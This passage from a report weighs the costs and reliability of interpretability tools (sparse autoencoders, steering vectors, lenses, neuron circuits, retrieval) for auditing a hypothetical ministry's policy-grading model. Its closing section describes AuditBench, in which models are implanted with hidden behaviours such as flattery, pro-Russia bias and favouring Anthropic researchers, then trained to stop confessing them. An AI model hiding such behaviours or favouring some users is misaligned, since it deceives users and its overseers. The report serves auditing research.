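The ministry can't know in advance how strongly to penalise active latents. A weak penalty leaves too many active latents to read, while a strong one makes the reconstruction poor. The usual solution is to train several SAEs with different penalties and compare them. Lieberum and colleagues count more than 400 SAEs in their main release, but more than 2,000 when they include the different sparsity settings, or about five for each. Training at five settings would take the ministry 161 H100-hours instead of 32. If all five SAEs train on the same activations, the ministry needs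 to collect them only once.

Each activation takes up 18,432 bytes at 32-bit precision, so 8 billion of them fill 147 terabytes, or half that at 16-bit precision. Lieberum and colleagues stored theirs at 32 bits and calculated that keeping activations for 10 to 100 days is typically at least ten times cheaper than generating them again. They were using Google's infrastructure, and they note that the exact numbers depend on the setup. For someone renting storage, keeping the activations can cost more than generating them again. At an assumed $20 per terabyte per month, the ministry would pay about $2,900 to store its activations for a month, compared with about $660 to run the model again.

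The alternative is to train while the target model runs and discard each activation after use. This needs almost no disk space, but if the ministry later wants a sixth setting, it has to run the model over the text again. Storing activations also requires fast disks. Lieberum and colleagues needed more than a gibibyte per second to keep training from stalling for a single SAE on Gemma 2 9B.

### Labels and staff

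The latents still need labels, which a language model can write. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) ran 10 million tokens through the target model and its SAE. For each latent, they picked 40 passages of 32 tokens on which it was active and had Llama 3.1 70B write a description. They put the cost at $200 per million latents, so labelling the ministry's 131,072 would cost about $26.

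That amount covers writing the descriptions but not checking them. To score a description, a second model reads it with a mix of passages and predicts which ones activate the latent. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports that labelling and scoring 540 latents cost about $50, of which $45 was for scoring. At that rate, the ministry would pay about $12,000 to label and score its whole SAE.

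A more careful procedure tests each description and revises it. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) reports that a few rounds of revision improve on one-shot descriptions. However, each latent then takes several model calls, which raises the price.

Nobody would read most of the labels for a whole SAE. The ministry can first find the latents that differ between its China-endorsed and America-endorsed policies, then label only the few hundred that differ most. This costs about $50, including scoring.

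Rare latents are harder to label because they have fewer examples. In an SAE with 131,000 latents for Gemma 2 9B, Paulo and colleagues found that on average 15% were never active in 10 million tokens and 30% were active no more than 200 times. With text closer to the SAE's training data, only 1% were inactive. A latent for an unusual behaviour may well be among the rare ones, so a tester looking for one should budget for more text.

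Staff time is probably the largest cost for a single SAE. We assume an engineer who has used such tools before costs $100 an hour and needs two weeks to set up the run, compare the settings and check the result.

| Item | Quantity | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| **Collecting activations** | 240 H100-hours | $660 |
| **Training, five sparsity settings** | 161 H100-hours | $440 |
| **Storing activations for a month** | 147 terabytes | $2,900, or almost nothing if discarded after use |
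| **Labelling all latents once** | 131,072 labels | $26 |
| **Labelling and scoring all latents** | 131,072 labels | $12,000 |
| **Staff** | 80 hours | $8,000 |

Without storage or scoring, the total is about $9,100. Doubling the computing costs to allow for inefficiency brings it to just over $10,000.

### Why a full suite costs so much more

One SAE covers one place in the model. If the ministry picks layer 22 and the relevant computation happens in layer 35, it may have to train another. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of white-box methods, calls computational cost a major barrier to wider use of SAEs because each layer usually needs its own SAE, and researchers often want SAEs at several sites within a layer.

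The standard sites are the output of the attention part, the output of the MLP and the vector that leaves the layer. Covering all three in every layer of Gemma 2 27B would take 138 SAEs. Training each at five settings would take about 22,000 H100-hours, or $61,000. A single run of the model can supply activations for every site, but only if the ministry trains all 690 SAEs at the same time or stores about 20 petabytes of activations. Storage would cost roughly $400,000 a month at the assumed price. Running the model separately for each site would cost up to $90,000 instead. The suite would have 18 million latents at each setting, and scoring labels for the latents at one setting would cost $1.7 million at the rate above.

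Lieberum and colleagues at Google trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, but even they covered only layers 10, 22 and 34 of the 27B model, and only the vector leaving each of those layers. The released SAEs have more than 30 million latents in total, and each was trained on 4 to 16 billion tokens.

*Gemma Scope* (2024), Google DeepMind's announcement of that release, reports that training the autoencoders took about 15% of the compute used to train Gemma 2 9B and required about 20 pebibytes of saved activations. Lieberum and colleagues describe the compute as more than 20% of what OpenAI used to train GPT-3. Both comparisons come to roughly 6 × 10²² operations. At half of peak speed, that is about 35,000 H100-hours, or just under $100,000 at the October 2026 rental price. Storing the activations at the assumed cloud price would cost more than that every month.

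The second release, Gemma Scope 2, covers every layer of Gemma 3 in five sizes, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. McDougall and colleagues stored about 110 petabytes of data for it and trained more than a trillion parameters. The release also includes tools that cover several layers at once, and these have different resource requirements.

One of these tools is the transcoder, a relative of the SAE that learns to predict an MLP's output from its input. It therefore describes a step of the computation rather than the contents of an activation, as an SAE does. In a cross-layer transcoder, each latent reads from one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Researchers use such tools to trace how a model reaches an answer over several layers.

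If every layer has its own latents and each latent writes to all later layers, doubling the number of layers makes the decoder about four times as large and requires about four times as many operations. McDougall and colleagues reduced the growth in operations to roughly linear with software that skips inactive latents, but they still had to spread the parameters over many devices. They trained full cross-layer transcoders only for the two smallest Gemma 3 models. For the larger ones, they trained crosscoders on four selected layers.

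Training a cross-layer transcoder for Gemma 2 2B, with 2 million latents and 1 billion tokens, takes about 3.8 × 10²⁰ operations, or roughly 210 H100-hours at half of peak speed. For Gemma 2 9B, with 5 million latents and 3 billion tokens, the estimate is 6.9 × 10²¹ operations, or roughly 3,844 H100-hours. At $2.74 per H100-hour, the cost rises from about $575 to $10,500, an 18-fold increase for a model less than four times as large.

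### When the up-front cost pays off

Let $F$ be the up-front cost of a tool and $v$ its per-use cost. After $N$ uses, the total is $F + Nv$. Setting the totals for a white-box and a black-box method equal gives the break-even point:

$$N^* = \frac{F_{\text{white}} - F_{\text{black}}}{v_{\text{black}} - v_{\text{white}}}$$

If both methods answer equally well, the white-box tool is cheaper overall after $N^*$ uses. It never becomes cheaper overall if each use costs at least as much as a use of the black-box method. That can easily happen, because a person still has to read the labels and run further tests to confirm what they suggest.

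Suppose the SAE costs $10,000 up front and $5 per question, while a black-box method costs $500 to set up and $30 per question. These per-use costs are only for illustration, and a later section looks at what black-box investigations really cost. Then

$$N^* = \frac{10{,}000 - 500}{30 - 5} = 380$$

The ministry should not train an SAE just to find out why six policies received strange grades. But if it investigates ten grades every working day, the SAE recovers its training cost in less than two months.

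Accuracy can change this result. Let $q$ be the share of questions that a method answers correctly and $c$ the cost of acting on a wrong answer. Each use then costs $v + (1 - q)c$ on average, and this sum replaces $v$ in the formula.

The difference in accuracy matters far more here than the price of the chips. If a wrong answer costs the ministry $100, and the black-box method is right 90% of the time and the SAE 70%, the cost per question including errors is $40 for the black-box method and $35 for the SAE. The break-even point then moves from 380 questions to 1,900. If the SAE is right only 60% of the time, its cost per question rises to $45 and it never pays off.

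Replacing the model has a similar effect, because an SAE is trained on one model's activations. Suppose the ministry changes its grader every four months and asks 50 questions a month. Each version then gets 200 questions. At $25 per question, the SAE saves $5,000, which is less than its extra up-front cost of $9,500.

Suppose the ministry can adapt the old SAE to each new version for $2,000, including the staff time to check it, and that updating the black-box tests costs $500. The SAE then breaks even on each later version after only 60 questions. The ministry is still $4,500 behind at the end of the first version, but it gains $3,500 on each one after that and comes out ahead during the third. Whether an SAE is worth buying therefore depends a good deal on how well it still works after the model changes.

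### Reusing an SAE

The cheapest option is to use an SAE that somebody else has already trained. Anyone can download the SAEs in the worked example, so the ministry would pay only for setup and labelling. If those cost $1,000, the break-even point falls from 380 questions to 20.

*Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares the main public suites, including Google's two, Llama Scope for Llama-3.1-8B, and the paper's own suite for the chat versions of Qwen3. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) covers every layer of seven Qwen models, the largest with 35 billion parameters. All are base models except Qwen3.5-27B, which is a chat model. Its SAEs take only the vector leaving each layer as input, so a tester who wants to study attention or MLP outputs separately needs another suite.

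The difference between base and chat versions also matters for the ministry, because Lieberum and colleagues trained their 27B SAEs on the base model, while a grader that follows instructions is a chat model. The two versions often have similar activations. On Mistral 7B, after further training on just 5 million tokens, a base SAE reconstructed the chat model's activations about as well as an SAE trained from scratch on 800 million. Even with 50 million tokens, this further training would take the ministry less than two H100-hours on Gemma 2 27B.

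McDougall and colleagues note that chat SAEs made this way are also easy to compare with the base SAEs, because latents with the same number usually keep similar meanings.

Starting from a smaller model's SAE can also lower the cost. In *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) learned a linear map (plus a constant) between the activations of two models of different sizes and used it to convert SAE weights from one to the other. Starting from the converted SAE could make training on the larger model 50% cheaper. For the ministry, halving only the 32 hours of training would save $44. If the converted SAE also needs half as much text, the ministry would also save half the cost of running the model, which is a much larger amount.

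Some SAEs need no adaptation when the model is trained further. *SAEPO* (2026) took an SAE trained on the base version of Qwen3-1.7B with ordinary web text, and used it while the model learned mathematics and coding by reinforcement learning. Of the 1,000 latents that were most often active before this training, 94.3% to 97.1% were still in the top 1,000 afterwards. *DLM-Scope* (2026) compared SAEs trained on the base and chat versions of Dream-7B, a model that fills in masked words instead of writing from left to right. When inserted into the chat model, the two kinds of SAE had nearly identical effects at every layer tested except the deepest.

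These results are encouraging, but they mostly cover common latents. A tester usually cares about something rarer, perhaps something that post-training created. For example, an SAE trained on the base version of Qwen 2.5 might reconstruct the chat version's activations very well but have no latent for the chat version's lean towards China.

Reconstruction itself can fail when the model has changed too much. Base SAEs did not transfer to the chat version of the first Gemma 2B, whose post-training had changed the weights unusually strongly. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) tested Google's SAEs on models that had lost some of their weights to make them smaller. It measured the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU):

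$$\text{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \hat{x}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \bar{x}\|^2}$$

Here $\hat{x}$ is the SAE's reconstruction of the activation $x$, and $\bar{x}$ is the average activation. An FVU of 0 means a perfect reconstruction, and 1 means the SAE does no better than always predicting the average. On a Gemma 3 model, the FVU was 0.011 before pruning. Removing half the weights raised it to 0.024 with a pruning method called Wanda, and to 0.077 with a method that simply removes the smallest weights. The second method also reduced the number of active latents per token from 11.4 to 4.5.

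The tester can find out whether a poor fit comes from the SAE or the model by training the old SAE a little further on the new activations. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) uses this comparison for models trained repeatedly on their own output. If further training restores the fit, the SAE was only out of date; if not, the model's activations have changed in a way that adapting the old latents can't fix.

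A released SAE can also look broken if the tester prepares the activations incorrectly. A few tokens, often the first in a text, produce activations many times larger than the rest. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that Google's SAE suites exclude start, end and padding tokens, while OpenAI's SAEs for GPT-2 require several steps of rescaling first. Qwen-Scope excludes very large activations but doesn't specify the threshold. When the researchers left these activations in, one SAE for layer 7 of Qwen3-8B had an FVU of 1.02, slightly worse than predicting the average. Anyone who gets a similar figure should check how they prepared the activations before paying for a new SAE.

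### How to tell whether an SAE is any good

Training always produces latents, and a labelling model will write a description of almost anything, so labelled latents are no evidence that the SAE has found concepts the target model uses. Researchers normally check the FVU and the number of active latents. They also replace the real activation with the SAE's reconstruction and measure how much worse the model predicts text. Lieberum and colleagues and McDougall and colleagues both say the field has no agreed measure of SAE quality.

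Good reconstruction is weak evidence that an SAE has found the true directions in a model's activations. Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions so that they could check which ones an SAE found. When some directions were common and others rare, as seems to be the case in real models, four types of SAE each explained about 71% of the variance. Three of the four recovered only 7% to 9% of the true directions, and the best recovered 43%. Almost all the directions they found were common ones. An SAE may therefore miss a rare behaviour that a tester is looking for, although artificial data may differ from real activations in ways that matter.

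On real activations nobody knows the true directions, so Korznikov and colleagues compared normal SAEs with versions in which some parts stayed random. In one version the decoder's directions could never change. In another they could change only a little. The results were close:

| Measure | SAE with random parts | Fully trained SAE |
|---|---|---|
| **Variance explained** | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| **Interpretability score of labels** | 0.87 | 0.90 |
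| **Detecting concepts from a few latents** | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| **Changing one fact without affecting others** | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The comparison is weaker evidence against SAEs than it looks, because these SAEs were still trained. In the version with limited changes, each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its random start. It could still have a component of up to 0.6 in a useful direction, which is very large in a space with thousands of dimensions. The experiment therefore shows that a tester can't use a score of 0.90 as proof that ordinary SAEs learned the right thing, but it doesn't prove that they learn nothing.

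In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) compared SAEs for a trained language model with SAEs for one with random weights. In many settings, the two had similar reconstruction and labelling scores. A random model has learned nothing, so its SAE latents can only reflect patterns in the input text and the structure of the network.

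The benchmarks also have problems. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited SAEBench, the standard collection of tests. Two of its measures score how selectively a tester can remove a concept by switching latents off. Scores on both fell as SAEs received more training, and Chanin recommends against using either. The most reliable test trains classifiers on 113 datasets, using only a few latents. With five latents, an accuracy difference of 0.008 between two SAEs is larger than the noise from repeating the test. But even this test had trouble separating similar SAEs. When Chanin compared four variants of one design, only seven of 34 measures differed between them by clearly more than chance, and four of the seven were basic reconstruction measures.

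Labelling scores are particularly hard to compare between papers. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) varied the text corpus, the sample of passages, the labelling model and the wording of the descriptions. Together these choices caused more variation in the scores than the type of SAE did, on every measure and both models tested. Average scores were often stable even though the scores of individual latents varied. On three of the four measures, the ten best latents from two random samples of passages overlapped about as much as chance would predict. A tester who picks latents by score should therefore check the choice by repeating the scoring on a fresh sample.

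The ministry needs an SAE that can answer the ministry's question, and it can test for this directly. It could take 200 policies, add a sentence about storing data abroad to half of them, and check whether the latents that differ most between the two halves have labels that mention this. It should repeat the test with several planted differences, including rare ones, and have someone who doesn't know what was planted read the labels. For comparison, it could train a second SAE with a fixed random decoder, for about $90 more, and try a method that needs no SAE, such as a difference of means. If the random-decoder SAE's labels reveal the planted sentences just as often, the ministry has no reason to trust the fully trained SAE's labels when it doesn't already know the answer.

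## Check whether a cheaper white-box method will do

Several ways of looking inside a model, including a difference of means, need no SAE. If the ministry can download the weights of its policy grader, it can try most of them in the time it would take to set up one SAE training run. Their main drawback is that most need a starting point, such as a suspicion, a pair of contrasting prompts or a particular output to explain.

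### Steering vectors

To make a steering vector, the ministry needs a concept it can name. Suppose it thinks the grader distrusts some endorsers. It writes 25 pairs of sentences, one trusting and one distrustful, that are otherwise the same. It then takes the difference between the two groups' mean activations at one layer, measured at the word that carries the contrast. Running these fifty prompts through Gemma 2 27B, at 200 tokens each, takes about a second of H100 time, compared with 272 hours for one SAE.

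Finding the right strength takes longer. Balasubramanian and Feizi (2026), in *Retrieval is Enough*, made vectors of length 1 for ten concepts and added them to the activations of Gemma 2 9B at strengths from 10 to 800. The vectors were most useful between 25 and 100. From 200 upwards, the model stopped following instructions and its replies were no longer fluent.

A judge model scored each reply from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. At the best strength for each concept, the vectors averaged 0.78 for presence but only 0.20 for the harmonic mean of all three scores, which is low whenever any one of them is low. So the vectors rarely added the concept without making the reply less fluent or less faithful to the instruction. Directions from Google's SAE did worse, averaging 0.42 for presence and 0.02 for the harmonic mean.

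A steering vector also picks up anything else that differs between the two sets of sentences. If the distrustful sentences are longer, part of the vector will represent length.

### The logit lens and its successors

With the logit lens, the ministry can compare the two versions of a policy at all 46 layers in one run per prompt. The lens applies the model's final rescaling and the unembedding matrix $W_U$ to the activation after each layer and lists the top ten tokens. But the output consists of single tokens, so an idea like "stores citizens' data abroad" can show up only as scattered tokens that hint at it.

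Newer lenses correct for the different format of the middle layers, but they need a fitting step. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. A Jacobian is a matrix that describes how each entry of one vector responds to small changes in each entry of another. The J-lens averages the Jacobians between a middle layer and the last layer, $L$, over many tokens of text:

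$$\bar{J}_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_L}{\partial h_\ell}\right], \qquad \text{logits}_\ell = W_U\, \bar{J}_\ell\, h_\ell$$

This leaves out the final rescaling. Fitting $\bar{J}_\ell$ takes gradients and many backward passes, but no labels. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that some tokens contribute very noisy gradients. Their J++ lens groups similar activations, fits a Jacobian to each group, and learns weights that mostly discard the groups with poor results. They have released fitted lenses, so users of the supported models can skip the fitting. *the logit lens zoo* (mischief, 2026) explains a family of variants, and a tester should check which ones need fitting.

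### Gradient attribution inside the model

The backward pass that scores the words in a prompt can also score parts of the model, such as its neurons. An MLP turns the activation it receives into a longer list of numbers, and each number $v_j$ then multiplies its own fixed vector $w_j$:

$$\text{MLP}(h) = \sum_j v_j\, w_j$$

Each position in the list is a neuron. Its value $v_j$ changes from token to token, but the vector $w_j$ that it adds to the activation always points along the same line. Gemma 2 27B has 36,864 neurons in each layer, or 1.7 million altogether.

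Let $y$ again be the logit of a high grade minus the logit of a low one. The ministry runs the China-endorsed version $x$ and the America-endorsed version $x'$, then scores each neuron:

$$a_j = \big(v_j(x) - v_j(x')\big)\, \frac{\partial y}{\partial v_j}$$

A neuron gets a high score if its value differs between the two prompts and the grade is sensitive to that value. The two prompts should have the same number of tokens so that their positions line up. If there is no contrasting prompt, the tester can replace $v_j(x')$ with zero.

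The formula assumes that the gradient stays the same between the two prompts, which is rarely true. A common remedy is integrated gradients, which averages the gradient over several steps between the prompts and needs one backward pass per step. A newer method, RelP, needs only one backward pass. It holds the attention weights and some other parts of the computation fixed, so that the rest behaves almost like a linear function near that input. These methods rank neurons by influence but don't show what the neurons represent.

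### Circuits without an SAE

A circuit is a small set of connected parts that together produce a behaviour. Researchers have often traced circuits through SAE latents because they thought individual neurons were too hard to interpret. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that earlier comparisons between neurons and SAE latents were unfair to neurons. Those comparisons used the MLP's output, which already mixes all the neurons' contributions, instead of the separate values $v_j$.

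They tested this on subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. After "The parents", for example, the model should prefer "are" to "is". They scored the neurons on 300 pairs of sentences, kept the highest-scoring ones as the circuit $C$, and tested it on 40 new pairs. In this test, they replaced every neuron outside the circuit with its average value and measured how much of the preference for the correct verb remained:

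$$\text{faithfulness}(C) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[m(C) - m(\varnothing)]}{\mathbb{E}[m(M) - m(\varnothing)]}$$

Here $m$ is the logit of the correct verb minus that of the wrong one, $M$ is the full model, and $\varnothing$ is the model with every neuron set to its average. A faithfulness of 1 means the circuit preserves all of the model's preference for the correct verb. Arora and colleagues also ran the reverse test, setting only the circuit's neurons to their averages to check that the preference disappeared.

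Circuits made of neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of MLP outputs. Neuron circuits found with integrated gradients were still somewhat larger than SAE circuits, but those found with RelP were about the same size. About 200 of the model's roughly 459,000 neurons were enough for near-perfect results on both tests. Training an SAE first would therefore have had no advantage for this task.

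Grammar is an easy case, so Arora and colleagues also asked the chat version for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found 257 influential neurons and sorted 23 with meaningful descriptions into six groups. When they suppressed the "Texas" group, the model named another state's capital. Only the group for the general idea of a state had no effect on the top answer when suppressed. For most of 50 similar questions, changing the strength of a single "say a capital" neuron could switch the top answer from the capital to the state.

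This took some manual work and relied on descriptions of this model's neurons from an earlier project, which had chosen the best of 20 candidates for each neuron. The connections between neurons are also much harder to read than a list of neurons. In the grammar task, a circuit needed about 100,000 connections to pass 80% faithfulness.

The ministry can avoid most of the labelling cost by running attribution first and labelling only the 200 most influential neurons. Labelling and scoring those neurons would cost about $19 at the price quoted earlier for SAE latents.

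### Do neurons mix unrelated concepts?

Barez and colleagues describe work from 2015 and 2016 that found neurons tracking quotation marks and line lengths in early language models. But researchers also found neurons that responded to unrelated things, such as one in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons stores several unrelated concepts in each neuron. If that is right, you have to separate the concepts before you can study them, which is the purpose of an SAE.

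The early evidence against interpreting individual neurons looked strong. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata recalls that a 2023 study of a small one-layer model gave the median neuron an interpretability score of 0 out of 14. Another 2023 project, which Cammarata started at OpenAI, could interpret only about 1.7% of neurons by its most generous measure.

Cammarata, who now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in an October 2026 essay that the field had misread this evidence. Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative values separately, because they can do different jobs, and estimates that in Qwen3-32B roughly 90% of these have one main job and about 7% have two related ones. Many apparent mixtures turn out to be gradual extensions of one idea. For example, one neuron that began by detecting the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself".

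The 90% depends on what counts as one job and on how many weak responses to include, as Cammarata acknowledges. For example, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that responds to questions about John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron mixes two unrelated subjects if judged by its inputs, but its output has one job, which is to add "John". The existing automatic description, based on when the neuron is active, doesn't mention John.

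In work published in November from an Anthropic research programme, Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This is compatible with the older finding that neurons respond to unrelated inputs, which concerns what activates a neuron rather than what it adds. The result suggests that a tester should look at both. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), they also used individual neurons as ready-made tools for steering models and detecting harmful text. The neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did. As detectors, they generally beat keyword search but usually did less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

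Two studies differ on how few neurons matter at a time. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), Goodfire's companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues studied a model that uses only some groups of its neurons for each token. When they removed the weakest 92.2% of neuron values within the groups in use, the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%.

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, allowed the same increase in error and tested 23 open models. The smallest Gemma 3 model had to keep 37.9% of its neurons for each token, and the largest had to keep 21.5%. The share falls as models grow, but the number rises about twentyfold. The largest Gemma 3 model has 62 layers of 21,504 neurons, so 21.5% is about 287,000 neurons for a single token.

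This is compatible with the 200 neurons that Arora and colleagues found. Their circuit only has to preserve the preference for one verb form over another, whereas the 287,000 neurons support everything the model needs to predict the next token. Neurons are therefore practical for explaining one contrast, such as the gap between two grades, but far too many are active at once for the ministry to read them all.

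Neuron descriptions also need testing. Given a description from Tigges and colleagues, a judge model predicted with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would be active in a passage, but the test compared active passages with random text. Similar passages that don't activate the neuron would be a harder test. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) says that nobody outside the leading labs knows whether these methods work on models with unpublished architectures, though some of the work probably transfers.

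### Looking up similar activations

A tester can also interpret an activation by finding others like it. Balasubramanian and Feizi built HARP to do this. They ran about 3,900 documents from the Pile, a public text collection, through the target model. For one layer, they stored around 26 million activations, each with the text surrounding its token. They first subtracted the average activation from each one, because otherwise a search mostly returns generic matches.

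An agent based on GPT-4o mini, a small language model, then investigates a target activation $a$ without seeing the text that produced it. It retrieves the most similar stored activations, reads their passages and guesses a common theme. It averages the activations that fit the theme into a direction $u$ of length 1, and removes that direction from the target:

$$a' = a - (u \cdot a)\, u$$

The agent then searches again with $a'$. If the theme has disappeared from the results, the agent accepts it as a concept and looks for the next one. If the theme remains, the agent tries a better direction. It can also write its own sentences and use their activations to decide between competing guesses.

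The ministry could subtract the activation for the America-endorsed policy from the one for the China-endorsed policy and use the difference to search for related passages. Passages about espionage would suggest a different explanation from passages about trade, and the ministry could test either explanation by steering the model.

Balasubramanian and Feizi compared HARP with an activation oracle and one of Google's SAEs on Gemma 2 9B. They reported AUC, the probability that a random example with the concept scores higher than a random one without it.

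| Test | HARP | Activation oracle | SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Detecting a named concept (AUC)** | 0.892 | 0.877 | 0.704 |
| **The same, with only closely related texts as negatives (AUC)** | 0.856 | 0.756 | 0.693 |
| **Guessing a secret word the model hints at** | 73% | 80% | 51% |
| **Guessing the user's gender as the model assumes it** | 94% | 91% | 72% |

The abstract lists secret elicitation among HARP's wins, but the oracle was clearly better at secret words, though HARP came close with just one search per guess. The test with closely related texts is also small, with only two to eight per concept.

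HARP did best at listing the main concepts in a passage, where it covered 1.9 times as much as the SAE and 1.6 times as much as the oracle. However, its store initially contained too little legal text to describe US congressional bills, so Balasubramanian and Feizi added legal documents. The trained tools got no similar help. Being able to make this correction is an advantage of the method, but users can do so only after noticing that something is missing.

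Balasubramanian and Feizi conclude that current trained tools don't extract much beyond what a search through the tools' training data would find. Their results support this for questions about what an activation represents, but not for questions about how a model reaches an answer over several layers, which HARP's tools can't express.

HARP needs no training, but building the store still costs money up front. Running 26 million tokens through the ministry's Gemma 2 27B would take about 47 minutes on an H100 and cost about $2. The activations from one layer would fill 240 gigabytes at 16-bit precision and cost about $5 a month to store at the price assumed earlier. Three days of an engineer's time to set up the database and the agent would add $2,400. The ministry would need new activations for another layer or a different model, though it could reuse the software. Each question also costs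 more than a single pass through an SAE, because the agent may take up to 25 steps to list the concepts in one activation.

### What an SAE still offers

The main advantage of an SAE is that it gives a short, labelled list of concepts for each token. Even 150 active latents, the highest target for Google's Gemma 3 SAEs, are far easier to read than 287,000 neurons.

This matters most when the tester has a lot of text and no idea what to look for. Suppose the ministry has 1,000 graded policies of 500 tokens each. Running Gemma 2 27B and the SAE's encoder over all of them takes about a minute of H100 time. The ministry can then rank the latents by how much more often they are active in policies with low grades, and read the labels of the highest-ranked ones. It doesn't need contrasting prompts. A logit lens could produce similar counts, but only for single tokens. With HARP, the ministry would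 have to investigate each of the 500,000 activations separately, or average them first and risk losing anything rare.

Labelled neurons are a partial alternative. At $200 per million neurons, the ministry could label every neuron in Gemma 2 27B once for about $340, excluding the cost of scoring the labels. It could then rank the neurons by grade in the same way, although far more of them would be active for each token.

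An SAE's list has gaps too, especially for rare concepts, as Korznikov and colleagues found with artificial data. If a suitable SAE can be downloaded, the ministry can scan its labels alongside the cheaper methods. If not, a suspicion about the endorser's country is enough for the ministry to try a steering vector and gradient attribution first. It should consider training an SAE only if it has no such lead.

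## Search for a hidden behaviour you cannot name

Suppose the ministry has a new version of its policy grader and also wants to use it for summaries and advice. Nobody has noticed a fault, but there could be one anywhere. In the largest comparison so far, cheap black-box tools did best at this kind of search. SAEs helped very little, although they look ideal for it because they don't need a suspicion to start from.

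That comparison suggests working in this order:

1. Have ordinary conversations with the model on many subjects, some of them several turns long. Some hidden behaviours appear in almost every reply.
2. Use scaffolded tools for prefilling, for continuing half-finished documents and for writing the user's turn. Some of these need more than a chat window, as the section on access explains.
3. If the weights are available, run white-box tools that somebody has already trained, and treat their output as leads.
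4. Test each lead with new prompts that could prove it wrong.

The last step matters most for white-box tools. If several active latents have labels about mining, for example, the ministry could submit pairs of policies that differ only in whether a mining company benefits. If the grades differ no more than they do for pairs that differ only in their reference numbers, the ministry should drop the lead.

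### How AuditBench compares auditing tools

The comparison comes from AuditBench. Sheshadri and colleagues made versions of Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattery and self-promotion, show up in most conversations, while others appear only in certain contexts. For example, one version subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another gives Anthropic researchers only positive feedback but treats everyone else normally.

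The researchers implanted each behaviour in two ways. In transcript distillation, the model learned from 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. In synthetic document fine-tuning, it learned from 40,000 invented documents about tests in which an assistant called PRISM-4 showed the behaviour. During the audits, every model had instructions that identified it as PRISM-4.

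According to the blog post by Sheshadri and colleagues, the models trained on documents at first confessed to their hidden behaviour on about 51% of test prompts, and those trained on transcripts on about 9%. The researchers therefore trained the models not to confess, using two methods. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) used conversations in which another model had rewritten the confessions. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) used the rewritten replies as good examples and the original confessions as bad ones. After KTO, the confession rates were about 2% and 1%, respectively. Combining 14 behaviours, two ways of implanting them and two ways of training against confession gives 56 models.

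The auditor was also a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which is small by late-2026 standards. In every setting it could chat with the target and add to the target's system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation. In 12 of the 13 settings it had one more tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it submitted ten guesses, and the attempt counted as a success if a judge model found any of them correct. The auditor made 16 attempts on each target, or 896 per setting.

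This is easier than a real audit in two respects. The agent was not penalised for nine wrong guesses out of ten, whereas the ministry would have to find out which of the ten was right. Every model also had a hidden behaviour, so the agent could never wrongly flag a model that had none.

### Scaffolded black-box tools found the most

Sheshadri and colleagues report these success rates across all 56 models:

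| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| **None (the default agent)** | 35.5% |
| **Scaffolded text completion** | 58.0% |
| **Scaffolded user sampling** | 53.2% |
| **Scaffolded prefilling** | 51.6% |
| **The same three tools without scaffolding** | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| **Conversations from Petri, an automated auditing program** | 30.9% |
| **Steering towards honesty** | 22.3% |

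Runs using chat alone reliably found the behaviours that appear in ordinary replies, and 60 of 64 found a less obvious one, a strong concern for animal welfare. Adding a plain prefilling tool made no difference. Success rose only with scaffolding, where a helper model wrote and ran 20 or 100 varied prompts at a time. The larger batch produces fewer than 13,000 tokens of replies, so it takes very little compute.

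In user sampling, the model writes the user's side of the conversation. This worked very well on the model that praises Anthropic researchers, a behaviour that the default agent rarely found and that none of the white-box tools helped to find. When the model wrote user messages, some of its imagined users said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then claimed to work at different AI companies and saw the favouritism. After SFT, the agent succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on the model trained on documents and 14 of 16 on the one trained on transcripts.

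The 58.0% average success rate for text completion depends heavily on how the models learned their behaviours. On models trained on documents, the tool succeeded in 86.6% of runs after SFT and 82.6% after KTO. The average therefore implies a success rate of only about 31% on models trained on transcripts. A model that learned its behaviour from documents about PRISM-4 is likely to reveal it when continuing another document, but a real model's fault may not come from such documents.

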